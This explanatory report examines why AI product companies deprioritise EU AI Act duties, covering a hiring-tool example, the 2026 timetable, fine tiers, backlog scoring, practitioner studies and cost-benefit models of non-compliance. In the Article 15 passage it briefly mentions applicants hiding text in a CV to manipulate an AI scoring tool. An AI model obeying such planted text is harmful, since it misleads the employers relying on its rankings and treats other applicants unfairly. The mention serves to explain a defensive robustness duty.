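# Why organisations deprioritise regulatory compliance for AI products

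## What the law asks of an AI product team

Regulatory compliance means meeting the legal duties that apply to a product and being able to prove it. A company that sells AI software has duties under data protection law, anti-discrimination law, the safety rules of its customers' industries and, in the European Union, the AI Act. Companies often know about a duty and still put features, launch dates and revenue ahead of it. Most research on why they do this relies on interviews, small case studies and surveys in which people describe their own employers.

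The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few practices outright. Systems with certain sensitive uses count as high-risk and carry the most extensive duties. Chatbots and content generators carry lighter duties, mainly to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and most other software carries almost none. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026.

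Take a company that sells a hiring tool. The software reads job applications, scores each applicant against the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. A chat assistant answers applicants' questions. In the Act's vocabulary the company is the "provider" and the employer who uses the tool is the "deployer". Annex III of the Act, the list of sensitive uses, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the tool is high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 contain the duties that concern the product itself, and for the hiring company they come to this:

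- Risk management (Article 9). The company identifies the harms it can foresee, such as lower scores for people returning from parental leave, tests for them, reduces them, and repeats the exercise for as long as the product is in use.
- Data governance (Article 10). It examines its training and test data for gaps, errors and bias. Ten years of one employer's past hiring decisions would need a hard look.
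- Technical documentation (Article 11). Before sale it writes a file from which an authority could judge whether the tool conforms, and it keeps the file up to date.
- Logging (Article 12). The tool automatically records events while it runs, so that someone can later reconstruct how an applicant ended up in 212th place.
- Transparency (Article 13). The employer receives instructions that give the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits. The employer in turn has to tell applicants that such a system is in use.
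- Human oversight (Article 14). The design lets a recruiter understand a score, override it, or stop using the tool.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The scores must be accurate enough for the purpose, and the tool must withstand manipulation, for instance by an applicant who hides text in a CV to lift the score.

The company must also run a quality management system, register the tool in an EU database and monitor it after sale. Before sale, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the tool meets the requirements. An outside body does this check for some high-risk products, but among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve one. The company therefore assesses its own hiring tool, and no outsider has to approve the release.

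Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, as might be true of a program that only converts CVs into a common format. A company that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before sale, and a national authority can ask to see it. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores individual applicants almost certainly profiles them.

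### Which duties apply in December 2026

The high-risk duties no longer start on 2 August 2026, the date given in guides from before July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the 2026 amendments into account, projects full roll-out of the main milestones by 2 August 2028. In the table below, the dates from August 2026 onwards come from the amending regulation.

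| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; national penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency towards people who talk to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on AI that produces intimate images without consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on sale before August 2026 |
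| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules (Annex I) |

So the seven duties listed above do not yet bind the hiring company, but several others do. The company may not sell a feature that infers people's emotions in the workplace, which rules out some ideas for scoring video interviews. It must make clear to users that its chat assistant is a machine. It must also take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI, although since July 2026 the European Union no longer expects companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply in full, whatever the AI Act's timetable.

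The same amendment removed one obstacle to early preparation. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law tightly restricts. A new Article 4a allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. The company has to secure the data, keep it from third parties and delete it after correcting the bias. Providers can already use this provision to prepare for the 2027 date.

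### What a breach can cost

Article 99 of the Act sets three tiers of fines. The top tier, which most people quote, is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and it covers only the practices that Article 5 prohibits (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). A provider that neglects its high-risk duties, or the transparency duties for chatbots and generated content, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3%. Supplying authorities with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

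For a large company, the ceiling is the higher of the two figures. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, with fewer than 250 staff), including start-ups, it is the lower, according to the summary in *Article 99*, an annotated copy of the provision by the software consultancy INNOQ. In July 2026 the European Union extended the lower ceiling to "small mid-caps", the next size up with fewer than 750 staff, but only for the middle and bottom tiers. The ceilings for three imaginary hiring companies are as follows.

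| Company and yearly turnover | Prohibited practice | High-risk or transparency breach | Misleading an authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SME, €20 million | €1.4 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Large company, €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |

The small mid-cap has five times the SME's turnover, but its maximum fine for a prohibited practice is twenty-five times as large. For breaching the duties that matter most to a hiring tool, the SME can be fined at most €600,000, far less than the €35 million in the headlines. Authorities must take the economic viability of smaller firms into account when they set the actual fine.

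If a developer of a general-purpose model sold a hiring tool built on that model, for example, the Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the tool instead of a national authority. The AI Office can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company ignores an order, and it publishes its decisions with the company's name.

### From the statute to the backlog

Somebody on the product team has to turn these legal requirements into work, which software teams divide into functional and non-functional requirements. A functional requirement is something the product must do for its user, such as ranking job applications. A non-functional requirement is a quality or constraint the product must satisfy, such as security, logging or legal conformity. The distinction is not always clear for the AI Act. "Human oversight" sounds like a constraint, but in the hiring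 tool it means an engineer has to build a screen that explains the score and a button that overrides it.

The team keeps its pending tasks in a backlog, an ordered list from which it takes its next piece of work. A product manager orders the list and is responsible for delivery. Some companies also have release gates, checks that a product must pass before it ships. If a legal duty such as logging is a backlog item, it competes every fortnight with whatever the sales team has promised a customer. Making it a release gate removes that competition, because the product can't ship without it.

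Compliance exists at three levels: the law, the company's policy, and what the team does. The law requires logs, the policy might be that all AI products record their decisions, and the team might have left the logging task in its backlog for months. Kosenkov (2026) found this split in doctoral research in Sweden and Germany, summarised in *Towards Viewpoint-centric Artifact-based Regulatory Requirements Engineering for Compliance by Design*. Organisations often set up a separate process for legal requirements at company level, while development teams usually handle compliance ad hoc. In one of the underlying studies, on building privacy into software, only 2 of 15 practitioners used a systematic approach. The sample was very small, and the study concerned data protection law rather than the AI Act.

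Kosenkov also gives a reason why legal requirements tend to arrive late even when nobody is stalling. A lawyer can only interpret a regulation in relation to a particular system, so they need an early description of the system first. For this reason, Kosenkov calls legal requirements a "natural afterthought". Lateness alone is therefore weak evidence about a company's priorities.

### Deprioritising and what resembles it

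An organisation deprioritises a duty when it knows about the duty but puts other work first, so that compliance is late, inadequate or missing. An outside regulator or researcher sees only the result, such as a hiring tool without logs. The same result can have four other causes, each of which calls for a different remedy.

Because of the postponement, a hiring company that keeps no logs in December 2026 breaches no high-risk duty. It is still deprioritising compliance if it knows that the duty starts in December 2027 and roughly how long the work will take, yet orders its backlog so that the work cannot be finished in time.

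Some companies do little because the law requires little of them. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so the company may keep selling copies. A company that launches a hiring tool in early 2027, leaves the design alone and writes no technical documentation is doing the minimum the law requires. Software can easily lose the exemption, because a significant redesign after the start date brings in all the duties at once, including the conformity assessment. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that relies on the exemption while planning a new scoring model for 2028 is deprioritising compliance.

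Others lack the means. A nine-person start-up may have no lawyer, and for a long time even well-staffed companies had no technical standards to follow. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to conform once the EU has published the standard's reference. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The two European standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The European Union gave the missing standards as a reason for moving the dates. A missing standard makes compliance slower and less certain, but it is also a convenient excuse. One way to tell is to check whether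 a company has done the work that needs no standard, such as recording its tool's scores or deciding who may override one.

Deliberate evasion differs from deprioritisation in intent. The hiring company would be evading its duty if it knew that its tool ranks applicants but tried to hide this from the authority by describing it as a formatting aid, to claim the Article 6(3) exemption. A company that deprioritises compliance usually has the task in its backlog and keeps postponing it. Backlogs and meeting notes are therefore better evidence than the finished product for telling the two apart, though outsiders rarely see them.

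Not knowing the rule is probably the easiest of the four to mistake for deprioritising. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University surveyed 122 developers of medical AI from Singapore, China, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. NTU Singapore's *Gap in AI regulation awareness among developers raises potential concerns* reports that 67% of the developers' organisations had adopted no regulatory framework. Lack of awareness may partly explain this, since only 57% of the developers knew of even one framework. Most of them also thought that developers should be responsible for the AI they create, so indifference is not the obvious explanation.

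The two percentages put rough limits on how much deprioritising the survey could contain. If both are shares of the 122 respondents, then at least 24% and at most 57% knew of a framework and worked somewhere that had adopted none. That group is too broad a measure of deprioritising, because some of the frameworks are voluntary guidelines, and a developer can know that a framework exists without knowing that it binds their product. The developers were also reporting on their employers, and a junior developer may not know what the legal department has adopted. The survey also included developers at academic organisations, who knew fewer frameworks than the others.

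Developers at organisations that had adopted a framework were more familiar with the frameworks than other developers. Adoption may teach staff about them, or knowledgeable staff may push for adoption, and a single survey can't separate the two. If adoption teaches staff, some of the ignorance results from management's earlier choices. For example, the hiring company's engineers could be unaware of the logging rule in Article 12 because their managers cancelled the training to make room for a launch. In that case, the managers would have deprioritised a different duty, the one on AI literacy, which already applies.

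## How legal duties lose out to features in product planning

Before a legal duty becomes part of a product, somebody has to read the law, somebody has to turn it into a requirement, and a product team has to add the requirement to its backlog, estimate the work, schedule it and release the result. The duty can be dropped at any of these steps, even if everyone in the company has heard of it. Article 11 of the AI Act, which requires technical documentation, is a useful example because the work is large and the product's users never see it.

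### From Article 11 to a release

Article 11 requires the hiring company to write a file covering the points in Annex IV of the Act. One of these is a description of the system's architecture that explains how the software components build on one another. The Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be, so one diagram might be enough, or an authority might expect several pages on each component.

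Somebody therefore has to interpret the text. A lawyer has some idea of what an authority would accept and an engineer knows the components, but neither can write the requirement alone. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU who deal with machine-learning systems, ten in data roles and four in legal and compliance roles. A data analyst at a transport company described a typical misunderstanding, in which the technical staff expected the legal team to review certain procedures while the legal team thought the technical staff had them under control. At the hiring company, a misunderstanding like this would mean that nobody wrote a requirement for Article 11.

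Even if somebody writes the requirement, it still needs a place in the backlog, and most backlog items start with a person who wants something. A recruiter wants to filter applicants by location, or a salesperson has promised a customer a link to the calendar. No recruiter asks for an architecture description, so an employee has to write the item and defend it at several planning meetings.

Next, the developers estimate the effort each item will take. They will probably give a high estimate to an item called "AI Act documentation", because nobody can tell when it would be finished and every later change to the tool means updating the file. The team then plans its next sprint, a fixed period of work that usually lasts two weeks. An item too big for one sprint stays in the backlog until somebody splits it up.

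During the sprint, automated tests run whenever a developer changes the code. If a change breaks the ranking of applicants, a test fails and the team repairs it, but the tests don't detect missing documentation. A company could build a check that blocks a release when the documentation is missing or out of date, but this seems to be rare. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026, most of whom were working on projects that the AI Act affects. None reported compliance checks in the automated pipeline that builds and tests their software. Those who did check compliance mostly worked through checklists, tables and wikis by hand, or used AI under documented controls.

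Legal review usually comes last, when the product works, the sales team has announced a date, and the missing documentation is the only obstacle. Kosenkov points out that lawyers need a system to look at, which explains part of the delay, but Wang and Groth's interviewees described more delay than that requires. Technical and legal staff both said they wanted to work together earlier. When lawyers came in late, the technical teams struggled to change the design or the documentation in the time left. In a discussion of models that turn out to perform badly for some groups of people, a data scientist at a bank told Wang and Groth, "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live."

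### How a scoring rule ranks the work

Many teams order their backlog with a formula. A common one, which practitioners call "weighted shortest job first", adds up three benefits and divides by the effort:

priority = (value + urgency + risk reduction) / effort

Value is what users or the business gain. Urgency is what the company loses by waiting, and risk reduction is how far the work lowers the chance of problems later. Dividing by effort puts the shorter of two equally useful tasks first. The table below shows invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 13, that a product manager at the hiring company might give three items.

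| Backlog item | Value | Urgency | Risk reduction | Effort | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature that a customer has asked for | 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Logging that also helps debugging | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Technical documentation, deadline near | 1 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Technical documentation, deadline far off | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.9 |

When the deadline is far off, the documentation scores about a third as much as the feature. The documentation leads by four points on risk reduction, but the feature leads by four on urgency and seven on value, and it takes less effort.

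Logging is also a legal duty, but it scores nearly as high as the feature because developers can use the logs to find bugs. If the product manager saw no use for logs beyond legal compliance and gave them a value of 1, the score would fall to (1 + 3 + 5) / 5 = 1.8, even though the law and the code would be the same. A duty's place in the backlog can thus depend on whether the person scoring it knows its other uses.

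Even when a near deadline raises the documentation's urgency to the maximum, its score reaches only 2.4. Any feature like the one in the table will score higher, and new features arrive every sprint. Deadlines can also be postponed, as the one for hiring tools was in July 2026. A team that had scored its documentation at 2.4 in the spring could then lower it back to 0.9 and still be applying its formula correctly.

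The documentation would score (1 + 13 + 13) / 8 = 3.4 and come first if the product manager rated its risk reduction at 13 when the deadline was near. Splitting the item would raise the score further. An architecture diagram alone, with an effort of 2, would score (1 + 13 + 1) / 2 = 7.5 near the deadline, because each part keeps the full urgency while the effort shrinks. So the formula doesn't have to rank the duty below features, and the product manager, whose employer probably judges them on delivery, has plenty of freedom in choosing the numbers.

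Even with better inputs, the formula treats a legal duty as one benefit among others, so a sufficiently popular feature can always outweigh it. The score doesn't reflect whether the company may lawfully sell the tool without the file.

With a release gate, the legal duty no longer competes with features for priority. The hiring company could decide that from December 2027 no new version ships unless the technical documentation covers every point in Annex IV and describes the current model. The documentation would then need no priority score. The team could still put it off, but that would delay the release, so everyone who wanted the next feature would also want the documentation finished. However, the gate would hold up an urgent bug fix unless the company allowed exceptions, and it works only if somebody has the authority to block a release.

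### Fourteen requirements at a start-up

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a start-up team ranking its AI Act duties. The company makes software that supports training and work in industrial settings, and had about ten people in development and related roles. It already held ISO certificates for information security and AI management. None of its products counted as high-risk, but its leaders had decided to prepare in case that changed. Jarvers studied the company while serving as its AI Governance Officer, and Papakyriakopoulos had no connection to it.

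Jarvers drew 14 requirements from the Act, mainly from Articles 9 to 15, and reviewed them with the chief technology officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four full-stack developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes to discuss them. The leadership would not allow more time, and Jarvers fitted the session into a strategy meeting that was already scheduled. In three groups, the employees wrote down what the company currently did about each requirement and proposed further steps. The whole group then plotted the 14 resulting strategies by impact and effort.

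Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in the results:

- **Convergence.** The requirement matched something the team already wanted. Customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, so the engineers wanted a record of what the AI had done, and one logging tool could serve both them and Article 12.
- **Existing practice.** The team already did what the law requires. The chatbot's name, icon and opening message made clear that users were dealing with AI.
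- **Disconnection.** The team saw no benefit to the product. Technical documentation and formal risk management looked like paperwork. Data governance was unclear to a company that used other firms' models and trained none of its own.

Some requirements showed both of the first two patterns. Most of the transparency and human oversight duties fell in or near the "quick wins" area of the map (high impact, low effort). Logging and the other performance duties were "big projects" (high impact, high effort). Technical documentation, risk management and data governance fell in the "money pit" (low impact, high effort).

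Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos explain the positions on the map by who benefits from the work. Participants rated work highly if it helped users or developers, and low if it mainly helped auditors and regulators. They judged that documentation took a lot of effort and added little value, much like the invented scores above. The map had no axis for legal obligation, so it is hard to see how a task could have scored higher simply because the law required it.

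Immediately after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance requirements compete with product improvements for limited time and resources. Some written comments were more positive. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and another found it interesting to treat the rules as a starting point for improving the product "instead of being annoyed by them". People can come to see governance more favourably without having more time for it.

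Jarvers and the chief technology officer turned the proposals into a twelve-month plan, with tickets in the team's ordinary project system. The paper follows three of the actions over the first eight weeks.

| Action | Working time | Result | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up the logging tool | about 32 hours | In use, including in the live product | Logs identify the customer organisation but not the individual user, which the Act requires for certain high-risk systems |
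| Check that users know they are dealing with AI | about 2 hours | Existing design judged sufficient, and a record written | Nothing required |
| Draw architecture diagrams | about 8 hours | Diagrams at three levels of detail | Most of the Annex IV file |

The team wanted the logging tool, but it still had to compete for time. When two developers ran into a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer gave them only one more day because a customer's delivery date was close. They finished in time, but if the problem had been harder, the tool would presumably have gone back to the backlog.

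The developers rated the documentation's benefit beyond compliance as "negligible". They also had a reason to wait, because the European Commission had still not published the Act's simplified documentation form for small companies twenty months after the Act came into being. A small company that wrote the full file early might have had to redo it in another structure. Their delay came partly from deprioritisation and partly from a lack of guidance, which also slows down companies that are willing to comply.

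Jarvers's double role affects how far these findings can be trusted. Jarvers designed and presented the workshop and had a professional interest in its success. The survey asked for participants' names, so eight people gave their views on compliance to the colleague in charge of it, minutes after that colleague's own session. Politeness may explain some of the "necessary evil" remarks, but it is less likely to explain why seven people said that governance competes with product work, since that was the less welcome answer. An outside co-facilitator took independent notes, and Papakyriakopoulos reviewed the research design every week. The company was also well placed to comply, with certificates, a governance officer and willing leaders, so a team with none of these would probably rank legal duties no higher.

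### What practitioners elsewhere report

Lai and colleagues found a similar gap between how important people consider the AI Act and how much time they spend on it. Fourteen of their 15 respondents (93%) rated the Act as at least "rather important" for their organisation or projects, but only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Seven respondents (47%) spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking regulatory obligations, including those under data protection law. Some expected this to grow by as much as half once the Act fully applies, which would bring someone at ten hours to about two working days a month.

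Respondents mentioned the pressure of daily delivery as a reason for deprioritising compliance. In separate interviews, people said that companies often handle AI Act work on a best-effort basis, when somebody has time.

The survey can't show how much of this is deprioritisation. Only a third of the respondents worked in high-risk settings, and ten hours a month may be plenty for a project with few duties. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and think that their sample over-represents organisations already interested in the Act. Respondents in high-risk settings have the most duties, yet they scored 40 on a readiness index from 0 to 100, while the others scored 60. The gap may reflect deprioritisation, but it compares five people with ten, so chance could easily have produced it.

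Wang and Groth's interviews suggest why the hours stay low. Participants said that project timelines and performance reviews rarely accounted for work on data quality for legal purposes, and that they tended to do it when an audit or incident forced them to. One engineer's team traced where its data had come from only "when something goes wrong". Another participant, who checked a bank's models for compliance, spent weeks every year on a 200-page report. The bank presumably faced delivery pressure too, but its annual report was close to a mandatory checkpoint.

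Interviewees also differed in how they would respond to pressure. Wang and Groth described a promising dataset of unclear origin and asked interviewees what their teams would do. Several said they would refuse to use it until somebody had clarified the legal basis, while one said they might run experiments with it "just to see if it helps". Most interviewees came from large companies, and the researchers could not observe what any of them did in practice.

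### Whether developers add what nobody asked for

Developers might still fulfil a duty that is missing from the backlog on their own initiative. Experiments on password storage are the best test of this idea. A safe program stores only a hash of the password, a scrambled value from which an attacker can't practically work out the original if the developer has chosen a good method. Most developers have heard of this, and few would say it doesn't matter.

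In the first experiments, 40 computer science students built the registration page of a university social network. The instructions given to 20 of them mentioned secure password storage. Twelve of those students stored passwords securely, and none of the other 20 did. Many of those who failed said they would have done better for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested whether freelance developers were more likely to store passwords securely if asked. Posing as a start-up that had lost its developer, they hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos, and excluded one who suspected a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers who were asked for secure storage delivered it, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked. Several freelancers said the client's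 task description should mention security, and one went back to look for where the requirement was written.

Money and skill explain little of the difference. Six of the 20 freelancers offered €100 stored passwords securely at first, compared with 11 of the 22 offered €200, and in groups this small the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers asked 18 freelancers to add security afterwards, 12 managed it, at least to a basic standard. Half of the 18 needed about three hours or less. One called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, and another asked for €20 more. The freelancers had concentrated on making the page work, and the task did not mention that this included storing passwords securely.

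Eight of the 21 freelancers who were instructed to store passwords securely still failed to do so, some because they used Base64, an encoding that anybody can reverse. Thirty freelancers said they store passwords securely without being asked, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version. This is a reason to be cautious about any compliance survey in which developers describe their own habits. In a later repeat of the study, developers employed by German companies produced better solutions overall, and the instruction still made a significant difference.

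General planning helps less than a specific instruction. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), researchers prompted some developers to write a specification first, but these developers stored passwords only slightly more securely than the rest. Only 38% of the developers remembered to hash the passwords.

Developers still need to be asked for security when they use AI assistants. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password-storage task in 2023 and 2024 with 21 students and 80 freelancers, who could use tools such as ChatGPT. None of the five students without special instructions produced a secure solution. ChatGPT recommended a good hashing method to another student, who copied its other suggestions but left that one out. Among the freelancers, an explicit instruction to store passwords securely significantly improved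 the results, and also telling them to use AI did not weaken the effect.

The tools have improved a great deal since then, so a newer test better reflects current practice. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code build each of six web applications twice from the same description, adding general security requirements the second time. Testing confirmed 51 flaws in the versions built without the requirements, including all 13 of high or critical severity, and 24 in the versions built with them. Andročec generated each version only once and was the only person to judge the findings, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the versions built with the requirements had fewer flaws in all six pairs.

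Password storage is only a stand-in for the AI Act's duties and, if anything, an easy case, because the developers knew that passwords are sensitive and could fix the problem in hours. An engineer at the hiring company is much less likely to write an Annex IV file without being asked. If a duty isn't in the task description, the company should expect it not to be met, whether a person or an AI agent does the work.

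### Putting duties into existing routines

One remedy is to write the duties into the routines that teams already follow. Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, went through all 113 articles of the Act, condensed those that create work for a product team into 12 short items, and assigned each item to an existing habit or document. For example, teams discuss AI-related risks in backlog refinement, where they clarify upcoming tasks, and in the retrospective, where they look back on how the work went. In the sprint review, where they present finished work, they show how they have checked the AI's output.

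Several items go into the "Definition of Done", a list of conditions that every piece of work must meet before the team counts it as finished. The list works as a small release gate. If the hiring company's definition included up-to-date documentation, a new ranking feature would not be finished until somebody had described it, and the team would spread the eight points of effort in the scoring example across its features.

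Eleven practitioners rated the items in a survey and discussed them in interviews in late 2025. For most items, the median rating was 4 out of 5 for clarity, relevance and feasibility. Documentation met the most resistance here too. The item on documenting AI's influence on the team's work got only 3 for feasibility, and one participant strongly disagreed that it was feasible, the only such rating in the study. Participants thought the items would work only if they became part of daily work. Separate compliance meetings were the first thing teams dropped when a delivery date approached, and the paper also cites earlier research in which teams bypassed company policies to keep up their pace.

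No team had yet worked with the items, so these are opinions about a proposal. Participants were mostly coaches, managers and consultants, who don't have to write the documentation themselves. Teams without established routines would have to create them first, and participants disagreed about whether small or large organisations would find this easier.

Condensing the law also leaves out some of its requirements. Under the item for Articles 11 and 13, teams document their work so that the influence of AI is traceable. The hiring company could do that for every feature and still lack the description of the system's architecture that Annex IV requires. No lawyer validated the items in the study, and Schrader and colleagues advise companies to have legal staff review the wording before a team adopts it. That review would have to happen when the team writes its Definition of Done.

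## When waiting or paying a fine looks cheaper than complying

A product manager who gives a legal duty a low score is guessing what will happen if the team leaves it undone. A finance department can make the same guess in money. The economist Gary Becker set out the method in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking a rule as a choice. People do it when they expect to gain more than they would by obeying, after allowing for the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it. For a company that looks only at money, this becomes:

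comply if C < p × (F + R) + S

C is the yearly cost of compliance, p is the yearly chance of a sanction and F is the fine, so the expected penalty is p × F. R is the damage to the company's reputation if the sanction becomes public. S is the profit the company loses from customers who won't buy without proof of conformity. S isn't multiplied by p because the company can lose these customers even if no authority ever looks at the product.

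### Two companies and their thresholds

Suppose a maker of hiring software has a turnover of €40 million and few enough staff to count as an SME. For breaches of the high-risk duties, an authority can fine it at most 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million. Suppose also that compliance costs €200,000 a year and, for now, that R and S are zero. Compliance is then cheaper only if the yearly chance of the full fine exceeds 200,000 / 1,200,000, or about 17%, which means an authority would have to impose the maximum on roughly one in six non-compliant companies every year.

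A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If compliance costs it €5 million a year, the threshold is 1.7%. Its compliance costs are 25 times the smaller company's, but its maximum fine is 250 times as large.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly turnover | €40 million | €10 billion |
| Maximum fine (3%) | €1.2 million | €300 million |
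| Yearly cost of compliance | €200,000 | €5 million |
| Threshold if the fine is the maximum | 17% | 1.7% |
| Threshold if the fine is a tenth of the maximum | None, because the fine costs less than compliance | 17% |

Actual fines may be far below the maximum. If the smaller company were fined a tenth of the maximum, it would pay €120,000, and breaking the law would be cheaper than complying even if the fine were certain.

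The thresholds also depend on how long the spending lasts. If a single payment of €200,000 covers five years, and an authority would fine the company at most once in that time, a 3.6% yearly chance of a fine is enough to justify the spending. A manager who fears losing a year's profit may comply even when the chance is lower. The chance of a fine, p, is the hardest number to estimate because the high-risk duties are not yet in force, so there is no enforcement record to draw on.

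Becker also pointed out that a government can save on inspections by raising fines, since a fine ten times as large with a tenth of the chance of being caught leaves the expected penalty unchanged. The AI Act's percentage-based fines make this possible for large companies. The lower ceiling for SMEs prevents it, so an authority that wants a higher expected penalty for them has to inspect more often. The ceiling was meant to help small companies, but it also weakens their financial reason to comply.

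### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups there roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt they shouldn't keep the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

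A study of ten day-care centres and a fine of a few dollars is weak evidence about how software companies respond to fines. An AI Act fine also differs from a price because paying it doesn't give a company the right to carry on. Under Article 79, authorities can order a provider to correct a non-compliant system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Suppose the €40 million company earns all its revenue from the hiring tool and has a 30% profit margin. Two months off the market would cost it €2 million, more than the largest fine. Adding that loss to the full fine lowers the threshold from 17% to about 6%, so a company that counts only the fine underestimates what a sanction would cost.

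### When customers ask for proof

Suppose the smaller company puts the yearly chance of the full fine at 2%. Its expected penalty is €24,000 a year and compliance costs €200,000, so it saves €176,000 a year by not complying. Then a customer that spends €1 million a year asks to see the conformity assessment and won't renew without it. At a margin of 30%, the company would lose €300,000 a year. Compliance is now €124,000 cheaper, and it would still be cheaper if the chance of a fine were zero.

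Complying becomes cheaper for the smaller company when only about €590,000 of sales, or 1.5% of its turnover, is at risk. If the larger company puts its chance of the full fine at 1%, complying becomes cheaper when about €6.7 million of sales is at risk, which is less than 0.1% of its turnover.

Some customers have begun to ask suppliers about compliance. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, report on a workshop and on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 with companies and civil society organisations. A small legal-technology company told them that its customers already wanted to know whether it was aware of the high-risk duties. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, described tenders that require suppliers to confirm that their product meets, now and in future, all legal requirements "that may apply".

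A supplier can sign a clause like that without doing any of the compliance work. The clause changes the supplier's cost calculation only if the customer checks that the work was done, and Soeder thought that customers' purchasing departments still had little expertise.

### What waiting is worth

Many companies that put off compliance probably intend to comply later rather than pay a fine. Waiting also has its own value while the rules are still changing.

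Suppose the smaller company spends €120,000 of its €200,000 on documentation and the conformity assessment, whose form depends on the missing standards and templates. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new standard will force it to redo half of this work, the expected waste from starting early is €30,000. The other €80,000 pays for logging, bias tests and a button that lets a recruiter override a score. The tool will need these whatever the standards require, so waiting saves little on them beyond interest.

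Deadlines have moved too. A company that spent the €200,000 in time for August 2026 learned in July that it had paid 16 months early. If its capital costs 8% a year, paying early cost it about €21,000. It also lost whatever features its engineers could have built instead, while a competitor that had done nothing avoided both losses.

The value of waiting shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the work takes nine months, a company with a hiring tool has to start by early March 2027. After that, it either pays to rush the work or sells a non-compliant product for a while, and the expected penalty is no longer zero. A company could also bet on another postponement, which looks like a better bet since the one in July 2026. In an earlier interview with Hacker and colleagues, Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, feared that a postponement would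 ease the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later.

Another reason for small companies to wait is that the cheap tools for finding out what the Act requires are not yet good. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 online tools that tell developers which duties apply to their AI system. They completed the questionnaires of eight tools for six scenarios, including software that screens CVs, and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Many reports used conditional language and repeated the legal text instead of explaining who should do what. Coverage was better for risk classification than for data governance or cybersecurity.

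A company that trusts such a report may wrongly think it has complied, which is arguably worse than knowingly waiting. But a hiring company can still learn from these reports that it probably has high-risk duties, so the tool's flaws don't excuse a company that never looked.

### What German practitioners expected

Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025), in *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, interviewed seven people in Germany in July and August 2024, as the AI Act entered into force. The interviewees worked in organisations ranging from fewer than 20 employees to more than 100,000.

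A senior AI product manager at a large retail software company said that nobody was talking about the Act, partly because it was hard to grasp and partly because it wasn't yet binding. The manager expected some companies to reason, "I don't care if no one checks it", and doubted that anyone could audit the requirements as then worded. In the formula, those companies would be setting p to zero. A technology specialist at a very large IT company thought the lack of court judgments would make many people feel safe at first.

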